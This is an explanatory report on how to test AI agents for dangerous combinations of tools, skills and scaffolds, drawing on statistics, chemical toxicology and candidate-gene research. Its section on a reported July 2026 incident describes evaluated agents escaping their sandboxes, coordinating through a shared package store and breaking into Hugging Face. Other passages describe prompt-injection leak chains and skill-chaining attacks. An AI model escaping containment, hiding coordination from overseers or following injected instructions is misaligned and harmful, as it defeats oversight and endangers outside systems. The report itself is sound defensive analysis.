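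Unlike filters that try to recognize attacks, these limits work however many times an attacker tries. An agent with no way to send data out can't leak a file. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

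### How much is left to test

Removing one of n elements eliminates k/n of the combinations of k elements. Forbidding one pair, while still allowing each element without the other, eliminates k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of them. With 40 elements and combinations of four, these fractions are 10% and 0.8%.

The table compares these restrictions with two others. One forbids the six three-element leak routes in the office assistant's original threat model. The other divides the elements into groups and allows only one group in each session.

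| Restriction | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four | Sets of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 9,880 | 91,390 | 1.1 trillion |
| Remove one element | 741 | 9,139 | 82,251 | 550 billion |
| Forbid one pair | 779 | 9,842 | 90,687 | 825 billion |
| Forbid six leak routes | 780 | 9,874 | 91,177 | 739 billion |
| Two groups of 20 | 380 | 2,280 | 9,690 | 2.1 million |
| Four groups of 10 | 180 | 480 | 840 | 4,093 |

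Forbidding a combination known to be dangerous prevents that danger but leaves almost as many small combinations to test. Isolating groups of elements from each other reduces the number far more. With four groups of 10, testers could run every possible set within each group 299 times, enough to exclude a harm rate of 1% for each set, with about 1.2 million runs. They would not need to assume how many elements a harm requires, but they would still have to choose which requests and attacks to test.

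The counts for isolated groups hold only if nothing passes from one session to another. If an agent saves an attacker's instructions to memory or a shared folder, a later session with different elements may follow them. Testers therefore also need to check the barriers between groups.

### The cost in usefulness

Dividing 40 capabilities into four groups of 10, and allowing combinations only within a group, rules out 600 of the 780 pairs. If 1% of pairs are dangerous and the groups are chosen without knowing which ones, this blocks about 6 dangerous pairs and 594 harmless ones. People will have wanted the agent for some of those harmless pairs. An assistant that uses its owner's calendar to answer messages from strangers needs all three of Meta's properties.

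Defenders of restriction can reply that developers can keep a useful combination and require human approval at its most dangerous step. However, Meta acknowledges that people may approve requests without reading them, and that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. Developers can also use a threat model to choose groups that separate more of the dangerous pairs and fewer of the useful ones.

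### Abilities inside the model

A developer can disconnect an email tool but can't separate a model's knowledge of chemistry from its ability to plan, since both are present in every session. Even removing add-on skills may achieve little if the model can do the same thing with general tools. When Wang and colleagues gave models the same harmful request and varied only the installed skills, the models complied most often with no skills installed.

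Restrictions can still limit what a model does with its abilities. An agent in a sandbox without network access can't download a malicious program, even if it knows how. But a sandbox doesn't prevent harm that comes from the model's answer, such as advice on making a weapon. Meta says its rule should not be considered sufficient protection against agents that make attackers more capable.

### Forbidden sets come from a threat model

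Someone has to decide which combinations to forbid. Li and colleagues search for violations of four written policies, which cover leaks of sensitive data, the influence of third-party content, narrow capabilities that add up to high-impact actions, and changes that persist after a session. Their search would miss a dangerous combination that violates none of these.

The simple rules have already needed corrections. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because his own covered only data theft, while Meta's also covers agents that change things. He later added an objection that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe, though it can do harm even without private data. He noted that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

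A stricter policy avoids some of this dependence by allowing only combinations that someone has reviewed, so the agent can't use one that nobody thought of. OpenAI similarly recommends blocking new tools and features until the responsible person has reviewed them. Reviewers can still approve a dangerous combination by mistake, though, and every useful combination has to wait for a review.

### Recombination after release

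A developer's restrictions may not hold once users add their own tools. Willison warns that vendors can't protect people who mix tools from different sources, a practice that common standards for connecting tools encourage. A check at installation helps only if the software that runs the agent performs it.

Spera's argument also applies to agents that each follow Meta's rule. Suppose one agent reads web pages and private files but can't send anything, while another reads any text it receives and can send email. Each has two of the three properties, so neither developer would see the full combination. But if a user regularly passes the first agent's output to the second, a malicious web page can cause the first to output private data along with instructions for the second to email that data to the attacker.

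A company can reduce this risk by keeping an inventory of its agents and routing their actions through a system that enforces its rules. Individuals who combine products at home usually have no such system. OpenAI warns that even in a company, controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less controlled tools, whose combinations may be neither tested nor restricted.

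## Are dangerous interactions in AI systems few, and do the parts give warning?

How much testing an agent needs depends on whether only a few combinations are dangerous (effect sparsity) and whether their elements show any sign of danger beforehand (heredity). Either assumption can hold without the other. Engineering experiments gave some support to both, but the evidence about AI systems is newer and more limited.

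### How many pairs of agent skills are risky

Wang and colleagues made the largest count so far, using a method they call SkillReact. They downloaded 1,520 agent skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their software searched each skill's code and description for eight broad capabilities, then compared the results with ten forbidden patterns, each a set of two or three capabilities. On their own, 869 skills matched a pattern. The other 651 passed, and these form 211,575 pairs.

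The software flagged a pair if the two skills together had every capability in a forbidden pattern. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Wang and colleagues designed it to miss little, so it raised many false alarms. For example, a skill could count as having network access because its documentation mentioned uploading data.

Wang and colleagues then audited a sample of hits, where a hit is one pair matching one pattern. Many pairs matched several patterns, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits in total. For each pattern, two language models judged 20 hits and a person made the final decision. A hit was valid if the skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. After weighting each pattern by its number of hits, they estimated that 18.2% of hits were valid, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

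| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 22.25% | Flagged pairs, as a share of all pairs |
| 18.2% | Valid hits, as a share of all hits |
| 4.05% | Estimated risky pairs, as a share of all pairs |
| 6.78% | Estimated valid hits, divided by the number of all pairs |

The 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs, is 18.2% of 22.25%. This calculation applies a rate for hits to pairs, so it assumes that the share of flagged pairs that are risky equals the share of hits that are valid. That would be true if each pair's hits were all valid or all invalid, and risky pairs had as many hits as other flagged pairs. If risky pairs tend to have more hits, the true figure could be lower than 4.05%. It can't be higher than the number of valid hits divided by the number of pairs, because every risky pair has at least one valid hit. That ceiling is an estimated 6.78%, or about 10% at the top of the audit's interval.

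The audit was small. One pattern accounts for 43% of all hits, and only 2 of its 20 sampled hits were valid. Two more valid hits in that sample would have raised the overall share of valid hits from 18.2% to 22.5%. The auditor saw the language models' verdicts before deciding, and upheld all 159 verdicts on which the two models agreed. Nobody independently checked the auditor's decisions.

If 4.05% of the pairs in the 40-element example were dangerous, that would be about 32 pairs, four times as many as at the 1% rate used in earlier calculations. Tests with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05 would then find about 25 of them and raise about 37 false alarms. About 60% of the findings would be false, compared with 86% at the 1% rate.

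However, Wang and colleagues counted plausible risks and didn't measure increases in harm, so a pair they counted as risky might never cause harm in practice. They also didn't audit the 164,500 pairs that their software passed, so they could not have found a danger outside the ten patterns. They left triples for later work.

### Whether the pair causes the harm

Wang and colleagues also ran a control experiment on one type of flagged pair. They gave six language models the same harmful request and changed only which skills the prompt described. Each model had three attempts in each condition.

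| Skills described in the prompt | Attempts in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| First skill of the pair | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Both skills of the pair | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 (67%) |

Compliance was highest without any skills, and it was no higher with the flagged pair of skills than with an unrelated pair. The request and the model's willingness to follow it therefore explain the harm better than the pair does. That willingness varied widely between models. In a related test with the same request, some models complied fully in all nine attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

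The first four rows also show how an additive interaction can mislead. Here it is 61 − 67 − 61 + 94, or about 28 points allowing for rounding. It is positive only because each skill reduced compliance by itself and adding the second did not reduce it further, but a tester who looked only at the interaction would suspect a dangerous pair. The interaction could also easily be due to chance, because with 18 attempts per condition its standard error is about 20 points.

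The six models had no tools, so the skills could change what a model was willing to write but not what it could do. The control therefore shows only that the pair did not make these models more willing. In a working agent, a pair might supply an ability that the request needs.

Pairing skills did matter in the tool-using agents that Xie and colleagues tested. Besides the discovery and execution skills described earlier, they tested whether a favourable review from one skill would lead an agent to carry out a harmful installation. Across five models, the rate of harmful installations rose from 1.1% without the review to 83.9% with it.

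In both experiments, the separate tests gave almost no warning. But Xie and colleagues built their cases to produce this pattern, so the results show that such interactions exist but not how common they are among skills that people install together.

### Interactions among the words of a prompt

More direct evidence for heredity comes from research on how language models respond to their inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied features, which are parts of an input such as words, sentences or patches of an image. They hid random sets of features, recorded how the model's output changed, and fitted a formula with a coefficient for each influential feature or combination of features.

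The formulas were sparse. A film review of 256 words contains 32,640 pairs of words, but keeping about 200 coefficients gave roughly the same accuracy as keeping all of them.

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues listed the combinations with the k largest coefficients. For each combination, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining combination was also on the list. The direct subset rate is the share that were, averaged over all combinations on the list. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set (the average output), feature 1, feature 2, and the pair of features 1 and 3. The first three score 100%. The pair scores 50%, because feature 1 is on the list but feature 3 is not. The direct subset rate is therefore 87.5%.

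In 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-caption task, the rate was consistently above 80%, so higher-order interactions usually came with their lower-order subsets. By using this hierarchy, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as an earlier method that relied on sparsity alone.

The 80% rate somewhat overstates heredity because it includes single features. A single feature has only one subset to check, the empty set, which is almost always on the list. If half the coefficients belonged to single features or the empty set and had a rate of 100%, an overall rate of 80% would mean only 60% for the combinations.

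The formulas also use centred coding, so a harm that needs both A and B would have a direct subset rate of 100%, even if neither caused harm alone. The finding therefore supports looking for main effects in balanced experiments, but not testing elements one at a time.

The result also may not apply directly to capabilities. Removing a tool changes what an agent can do, which is different from hiding a word in a model's input. Each formula describes only one input, but a capability can matter across many requests and steps. The two tasks used to measure hierarchy relied on DistilBERT and CLIP, small models that score text or images and don't act as agents. An agent's tools may be much more likely to have strict requirements. For example, an agent needs a way to send a file before it can leak one.

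### Experiments that vary the model and its scaffold

A scaffold is the software around a model that manages its prompts, tools and intermediate steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that in most earlier evaluations, researchers treated the scaffold as part of the apparatus and didn't vary it. That makes interactions hard to measure, because an experiment with one scaffold can't show whether another would change the result.

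In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, each with direct prompts and with three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The table shows how much of the variation in safety scores each factor or interaction explained.

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark together | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark together | 1.5% |
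| Model and scaffold together | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |

The three main effects explain far more of the variation than the interactions do, but most of that variation comes from differences between benchmarks, which measure different things. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explains about three times as much as the scaffold alone, partly because it combines nine independent comparisons while the scaffold's main effect combines three. The average size per comparison is about the same for both. In the engineering experiments, by contrast, the typical main effect was about four times as large as the typical pair interaction.

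One result shows that testers who rely on heredity can miss large interactions. A map-reduce scaffold splits a task into parts, has the model answer each one, and combines the answers. On a benchmark for sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them, this scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with it, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Testers who dropped the scaffold because it had no significant main effect on this benchmark would have missed both changes.

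Some of the scaffold's effects may come from how they were measured. The scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model worked on the parts, and Gringras found that changing the question format could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. His benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, not dangerous capabilities.

Other experiments found that effects depend on the model. Xie and colleagues tested whether advice from one skill would make an agent approve risky requests. The approval rate rose by 18.3 points on average, but the change ranged from a 41.1-point rise for Kimi-K2 to a 2.2-point fall for GPT-5.4. In a much smaller comparison, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models, but the gap was only one task under the other scaffolds, so the increase could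 be due to chance.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian models to estimate how 12 environmental features affect unsanctioned behaviour by 23 language models in 11 test environments. Strategic features, which concern an AI system's goals and incentives, explained about as much of the behaviour as the other features did. Their influence did not clearly change as models became more capable, but there was some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. That would be an interaction between a model's capability and its environment, and it doesn't show how often pairs of environmental features interact.

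A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate many such interactions together through partial pooling. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that researchers need to test the same pairing of model and scaffold on several benchmarks to tell whether the two interact in general or only on one benchmark. Such repeats are less common than repeats of a model alone, so estimates of these interactions rest on less evidence.

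### How often chemicals interact

Toxicologists have studied a similar problem for much longer. In *Quantifying Synergy*, Cedergreen (2014) reviewed experiments on mixtures of pesticides, metals and antifoulants (chemicals that keep organisms from growing on ships). She compared each mixture with a prediction called concentration addition, which treats one chemical as a stronger or weaker dose of another. For example, if 10 milligrams of A or 20 milligrams of B causes an effect, 5 milligrams of A with 10 milligrams of B should cause it too. She counted a mixture as synergistic if it caused the effect at less than half the predicted dose.

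| Type of chemical | Pairs tested | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 194 | 7% |
| Metals | 21 | 3% |
| Antifoulants | 103 | 26% |

The 136 antifoulant pairs in Cedergreen's abstract include 33 larger mixtures, 61% of which were synergistic, so low rates among pairs do not guarantee low rates among larger combinations. The rates may also overstate how common synergy is among chemicals in general, because researchers often chose mixtures they suspected of synergy, and Cedergreen thinks manufacturers probably chose antifoulants that strengthen each other. She concludes that true synergy is rare and that regulators should worry more about ordinary cumulative effects.

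The pesticide data also suggest that a chemical's mechanism may give warning of synergy. Cholinesterase inhibitors or azole fungicides appeared in 69 of 73 documented synergies, but in only 48% of the mixtures that followed the additive prediction. Both groups of pesticides can interfere with how organisms break down other chemicals. Knowing this could help researchers choose mixtures to test, even if a chemical's own toxicity gave no warning.

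*The Cocktail Effects on the Acute Cytotoxicity of Pesticides and Pharmaceuticals* tested every combination of six chemicals on a species of bacterium. The pesticide terbuthylazine had no acute toxic effect alone but significantly increased the toxicity of mixtures that contained it. This violates strong heredity, but weak heredity could still hold because other chemicals in the mixtures were toxic.

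The skills data have a similar concentration. When Wang and colleagues removed outbound network access from their software's list of capabilities, the share of pairs it flagged fell by 92%. Part of this drop follows from how they defined risk, since seven of the ten risk patterns include network access. Even so, testers might learn more from what an element lets other elements do than from the harm it causes alone.

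### An experiment that could settle the question

The evidence for sparsity is better than the evidence for heredity. Dangerous pairs seem to be a minority in the skills and chemical data, although a few percent can still mean thousands of pairs. The support for heredity depends heavily on how researchers measure main effects. Testing the skills separately gave almost no warning of the dangerous pairs, and averaging across models cancelled out effects that differed between them.

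A decisive experiment would choose elements at random from those that people use, so that the designers' suspicions did not bias the measured rate of interactions. It would also measure each element's effect alone and in balanced combinations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a small experiment with a suitable structure. The experiment tested an agent with every combination of three tools for translating mathematics into Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The same design could measure harm instead of success.

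Twelve elements have 4,096 combinations, so running each combination once would give 1,024 runs for every setting of every pair. If a pair's average harm rates matched those in the invented table for reading files and sending data, the standard error of its interaction would be about 2.5 points. Testing the 66 pairs separately, at the usual 2,040 runs each, would take about 135,000 runs.

If the 4% estimate were right, one group of twelve elements would contain only two or three dangerous pairs. Twelve such groups would contain 792 pairs, about 32 of them dangerous. Small groups are also better than one experiment with all 40 elements. If half of the 40 were present in each run, an average run would contain about eight dangerous pairs, and the harm might occur so often that nobody could tell which pair caused it.

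The researchers would then add 300 runs with no elements and 300 with each element alone. This would bring the total to about 96,000 runs for one model, or $9,600 at 10 cents a run. If each of the 32 interactions were 10 points, they could expect to find about 24 of them at a threshold of 0.001, with about one false alarm. They should confirm these findings with new runs and repeat the experiment with other models.

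They would also need to keep the requests and scoring the same in every condition. A harmful run should count as harmful even if the agent did not use both elements of a suspected pair. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in physics, recommends recording the execution environment, cost limits and any interventions, and treating them as experimental factors only when researchers vary them deliberately. Otherwise, a change in one of these could look like an interaction between elements.

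The researchers could then count how many elements of each interaction had main effects, first in the separate tests and then in the balanced ones. If all 24 interactions involved two elements with main effects, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 12% of the interactions they were able to detect would be exceptions. If the main effects that gave warning appeared only in the balanced tests, testers could still use heredity to choose pairs, but they would have to stop testing elements one at a time. If many interactions had no warning in either kind of test, testers would need to test pairs directly or choose them another way, such as from a threat model.

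## Do threat models point to the right combinations?

Choosing pairs from a threat model helps only if its writers can tell dangerous pairs from harmless ones better than chance. In the weighting example, the list held a tenth of all pairs, and it had to contain about a third of the dangerous ones before the weights helped. AI testers have few records of how well such lists do, but geneticists have many, because they spent years testing genes that looked promising on biological grounds before they could search the whole genome.

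### Candidate genes for depression

Early studies of depression could cover only a few genes each, so researchers picked genes whose known function might be relevant. The most popular choice was a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a brain chemical that many thought was central to depression. When results conflicted, some researchers suspected that the gene interacted with other factors. In the early 2000s, a study reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with one version of the gene. Other papers had cited the study more than 8,000 times by 2018.

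According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression by 2013. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 26 of them and found 7 significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce one or two, so the researchers' choices of genes seemed better than random.

Border and colleagues (2019) tested them again in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, whereas the typical earlier study of a gene-environment interaction had 345. They took 18 genes that depression researchers had studied at least ten times and registered their main analyses in advance. For 16 of the genes, they tested the most studied variant for interactions with childhood abuse, later trauma and poverty, on both the additive and the multiplicative scale. None of these 512 tests met their significance threshold of about 0.003, although one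 or two would be expected to do so by chance.

The variants did little better when tested alone. Only one had a main effect that passed the threshold, and each copy of it changed the severity of depression by less than 2%. One such result in about 120 tests is not surprising. This part of the study included five of the seven genes from the earlier meta-analyses, and none of their variants passed the threshold.

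Border and colleagues also found that the 18 genes on the list, as a group, were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, stood out in one data set but not in the other. The researchers then took the 16 strongest signals from a search of the whole genome and tested them in a separate sample. Three passed the threshold, about as many as expected given the test's low power. None of the 16 candidate variants passed it for the same measure of depression.

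Selective publication helps explain why the candidates looked so promising. In a review of 103 studies of gene–environment interactions, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Plausibility was also a poor guide to which interactions would replicate. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes many of the proposed interactions as biologically plausible, but says that any single common variant is unlikely to have a large, repeatable interaction because the risk is spread over so many variants. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* cites similar disappointments with candidate genes for well-being, but says the candidate-gene approach may still suit particular cases.

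Threat models have a firmer basis than these geneticists' hypotheses did, because people built the agent's tools and know what each one can do, whereas nobody could trace the steps from a serotonin gene to depression. That basis is weaker for steps that depend on how the model behaves, such as whether it will follow an instruction in an email, and a threat model may be little more than a plausible guess about those steps.

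### Linkage results as weights

Geneticists had more success when their prior information came from data. A linkage study follows families and looks for stretches of chromosome that relatives with a disease tend to share. This narrows the search to a region but can't identify the variant responsible. In *Using Linkage Genome Scans to Improve Power of Association in Genome Scans*, Roeder, Bacanu and colleagues (2006) turned linkage results into prior weights for the tests of individual variants. The weights increased power when the linkage results were informative and reduced it by only a fairly small amount when they weren't.

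In simulated family data, a search limited to the regions with the strongest linkage covered 2.5% of the exome, the part of the genome that codes for proteins. It found 52% of the variants that a search of the whole exome would have found. That is about 21 times what a random 2.5% would be expected to contain, although both searches had low power. The restricted search missed the other 48%, which is a reason to use linkage to weight the search rather than to restrict it.

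Weights that favor the wrong tests can give less power than no weights at all. In another set of simulations, misleading linkage results sometimes reduced power considerably. A safer alternative is stratified control, which separates the tests into groups with strong and weak linkage and controls the false discovery rate in each. Roeder, Devlin and Wasserman (2007) also grouped tests in *Improving power in genome-wide association studies*, and found that weighting by group often raises power even if many of the groupings are unrelated to the real effects.

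Researchers have also used these methods on real data. Yoo, Pinnaduwage and colleagues (2009), in *Genome-wide association analyses of North American Rheumatoid Arthritis Consortium*, applied weighted and stratified control to data on arthritis and data from a large heart study. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic association analysis using weighted false discovery rate approach*, used weights to search chromosome 3 and found one variant associated with blood pressure. Such applications can't measure the gain directly, because nobody has a complete list of the true effects, whereas in a simulation the researchers set those effects themselves.

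The closest equivalent of linkage data in AI testing is a record of other models' failures. In Wan and Wang's experiment, such a record was the best guide to choosing joint tests.

### A list of 612 chains of agent skills

The best evidence that reasoning about mechanisms can also work comes from Li and colleagues' search of agent skills. Their software, KnotScryer, links two skills only if it finds evidence that information could pass from the first to the second through the agent. The second skill must accept the kind of data the first produces, and the agent must be able to see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input. The software then looks for paths along these links that violate one of the four policies described earlier.

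It searched 13,598 skills that a marketplace had labelled clean and listed 612 chains. Li and colleagues attacked every chain in an isolated environment, with up to two attempts on each of three agent frameworks (the programs that run an agent). For comparison, they made two cruder lists, one by matching risk labels and the other by matching data types, and attacked 500 randomly chosen entries from each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with the same language model, GLM-5.1.

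| Framework | KnotScryer | Matching risk labels | Matching data types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Average | 85.6% | 16.5% | 18.2% |

Tracing how information moves therefore produced a much better list than matching labels did. The average over three models was 79.2%, so the result isn't specific to one model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cruder lists covered only 1,062 popular skills. On those skills, KnotScryer listed just 13 chains, and all 13 worked on at least one framework.

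These percentages are hit rates, the share of listed combinations that turned out to be real. They don't measure recall, which is the share of all real combinations that were on the list. A list can have a high hit rate and low recall if it includes only the most obvious cases.

Li and colleagues' own experiments suggest that their conditions raised the success rate partly by excluding chains that worked. When they dropped the requirement that the agent can see the first skill's output, the list for the popular skills grew from 13 chains to 126. Only 40.0% of attacks on these succeeded, but that is equivalent to about 50 working chains per framework. Dropping the requirement that the agent can supply the second skill's input produced 103 chains with a success rate of 33.2%, or about 34 working ones. The strict list can contain at most 13 working chains.

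The cruder lists also make it unlikely that the 13 chains were most of what an attacker could use. The list based on data types contained 1,047,207 links, and even at its lowest success rate, 1.2%, more than 12,000 of them would work. Links and chains are different units, however, so the two counts can't be compared as a ratio.

KnotScryer also does not cover information that passes between skills without going through the agent, such as through a shared folder. Li and colleagues call its recall "unquantifiable", because whether a chain works depends on the agent, the model, the task and the attack.

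### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A shared store of software packages played a large part in the most serious incident of 2026 so far in which AI agents under test reached outside systems. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but the agents installed software from the same store. They used the store to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

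OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated the danger.

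OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of three conditions: some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. That would make it a combination of order 3, but the true order may be higher, because the package store also had unknown flaws and the models ran with what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls reduced safeguards. OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Finding out which conditions were necessary would take further tests that remove each one in turn.

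OpenAI's threat models already covered parts of this combination. The tests were meant to measure a dangerous cyber capability, and OpenAI had designed the sandbox to prevent unauthorized network traffic, visits to prohibited sites and network activity that it couldn't trace. It says these controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The risks it names don't include cooperation between agents through the package store.

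The published cyber threshold described earlier refers to a model with added tools, without specifying whether that covers a thousand agents sharing their discoveries. However, OpenAI calls the coordination unexpected. The main lesson it draws for threat models is that organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by what individual attackers can keep track of. It adds that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that may not be apparent when people assess each weakness separately. OpenAI had most likely listed the capability and the need for a barrier but not this combination. That conclusion rests largely on the company's own account, and a company has an interest in describing its accidents as hard to foresee.

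### Guarding against hindsight

Whether a threat model "included" an incident depends on how broadly someone describes the incident afterwards. OpenAI had clearly thought of "an agent escapes its sandbox", since sandboxes exist to prevent that, but probably nobody had thought of the same incident described as "agents with impossible tasks organize themselves through a package store". A fair check must fix the list of elements, and how finely it divides them, before anyone looks at the incident.

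The date also matters. An agent left its first request for help in the package store on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline after finding that someone or something had gained administrator access. It blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way to exchange messages.

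Listing this combination in April might have taken unusual imagination, but by 7 July OpenAI's logs contained most of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the importance of the message board at the time. The warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight, so to judge how clear they were then, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

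A smaller incident shows how an inventory can miss an element. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A tester's list of every tool and permission would not have included those keys and code.

One or two incidents can't establish how often threat models fail, but more are now available. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed cases similar to OpenAI's. Reviewers could compare each incident with the threat models the company had published beforehand. They should also receive some invented incidents, without being told which are invented, to show how readily they find a match. If the threat models covered 30 of 40 real incidents, their estimated recall would be 75%, with a 95% interval from 59%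 to 87%. This estimate would apply only to dangers that caused an incident somebody noticed.

### Random tests outside the list

The direct way to find what a threat model leaves out is to test randomly chosen combinations from outside it as thoroughly as the listed ones. Border and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between the candidate genes and all the others.

In the earlier example, 78 of the 780 pairs are on the list. Suppose the testers find four dangerous pairs among the 78, then test a random sample of the other 702 and find none. The table shows how many dangerous pairs could still be outside the list, at 95% confidence, and the recall in that case. It assumes that every test result is correct.

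| Pairs sampled | Dangerous pairs that could remain outside | Recall in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 9% |
| 100 | 19 | 17% |
| 300 | 5 | 44% |

Even if a sample of 100 pairs turns up no dangerous ones, the list could still have missed more than four fifths of the dangerous pairs. The problem is worse for triples, where a clean sample of 100 from 9,880 could leave nearly 300 dangerous ones undetected.

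Developers could learn much more by pooling their results. Suppose ten of them each tested 78 listed pairs and 100 random ones, and together found 40 dangerous pairs among the 780 listed and 10 among the 1,000 random ones. Listed pairs would then be about 5 times as likely to be dangerous, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 10. A list containing a tenth of all pairs would include about 36% of the dangerous ones, just enough to make the weights in the earlier example worth using. These results would also suggest that the experts in that example, who rated the listed pairs as 11 times as likely to be dangerous, had been too confident.

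False alarms could spoil the comparison, because testing 100 harmless pairs at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about five, more than the four real findings on the list. The sampled pairs therefore need the same lenient screen and strict retest as any other wide search. At 2,040 runs per pair and 5,400 per retest, auditing 100 pairs would take about 316,000 runs, or $31,600 at 10 cents a run. Screening all 702 unlisted pairs would take 1.4 million runs before any retests.

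The people who attack the system should also not know which pairs came from the list, or they may try harder on those. They also need some freedom in deciding what counts as harm. If they score the random pairs only against the four policies KnotScryer uses, for example, they will miss a pair that causes a fifth kind of harm. For at least part of the audit, people should therefore read what the agent did and report anything its owner would not have wanted.

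## Can analysis choices create or hide an interaction?

People asked to report anything an agent's owner would not have wanted must use a lot of judgement. Testers also use judgement when they decide how long a run may last and which runs to discard. The methods for controlling false findings don't account for these choices. Bonferroni divides the threshold by 780 because there are 780 pairs, but this is right only if each pair gets one analysis and the testers would have used the same analysis whatever the data had shown.

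### Seventy-two ways to analyse one pair

Suppose testers want to know whether reading files and sending data interact. They have at least four choices to make. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What counts as harm | A completed leak; an attempted leak; anything a judge model calls harmful |
| Compute limit per run | 1, 2.5, 10 or 50 million tokens |
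| Scale of the interaction | Additive; multiplicative |
| Runs to exclude | None; runs with software errors; those and runs in which the agent cheated |

This makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 defensible analyses of one pair, or 56,160 for all 780 pairs.

The 72 analyses are not independent, because they reuse many of the same runs. If the results of any two analyses had a correlation of 0.8 and the pair did not interact, the chance that at least one analysis had a p-value below 0.05 would be about 33%, compared with 97.5% if the analyses were independent. At the 33% rate, testers who picked the most significant analysis of each pair would report about 260 false alarms among 780 harmless pairs, instead of 39.

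The same choices can hide a dangerous interaction. Suppose a pair does interact, and each analysis has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the same correlation, the chance that all 72 detect it is only about 40%. A developer who wanted a clean result and reported the least significant analysis would miss the interaction about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a single analysis chosen in advance.

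### One test is enough to go wrong

Running many analyses and reporting the best is often called fishing. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that researchers can have the same problem when they run only one. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analysis choices. If researchers fix φ in advance, the p-value is valid. But researchers often look at the data before they settle the details, so φ depends on y. They run only one test, but they would have run a different one if the data had been different.

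For example, testers might plot the four harm rates for reading and sending, then test whichever effect looks largest, which could be the main effect of reading, the main effect of sending, or their interaction. In a balanced experiment, the estimates of these three effects are uncorrelated. If none of the effects is real, there is about a 14% chance that the largest estimate will have a p-value below 0.05, even though the testers calculated only one p-value.

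Gelman (2016) says in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that a valid p-value also depends on which analyses the researchers would have run on other data, so counting the analyses they did run is not enough.

One scientific hypothesis can match many statistical ones, even when researchers had it before they saw the data, as they often say they did. Gelman and Loken make this point by comparing two studies of fertility and behaviour that the same journal published in the same year. One compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days and reported a main effect on the colour of women's clothes. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported that the effect on voting differed between single and married women, which is an interaction. Both choices fitted the theory, and many others would have too.

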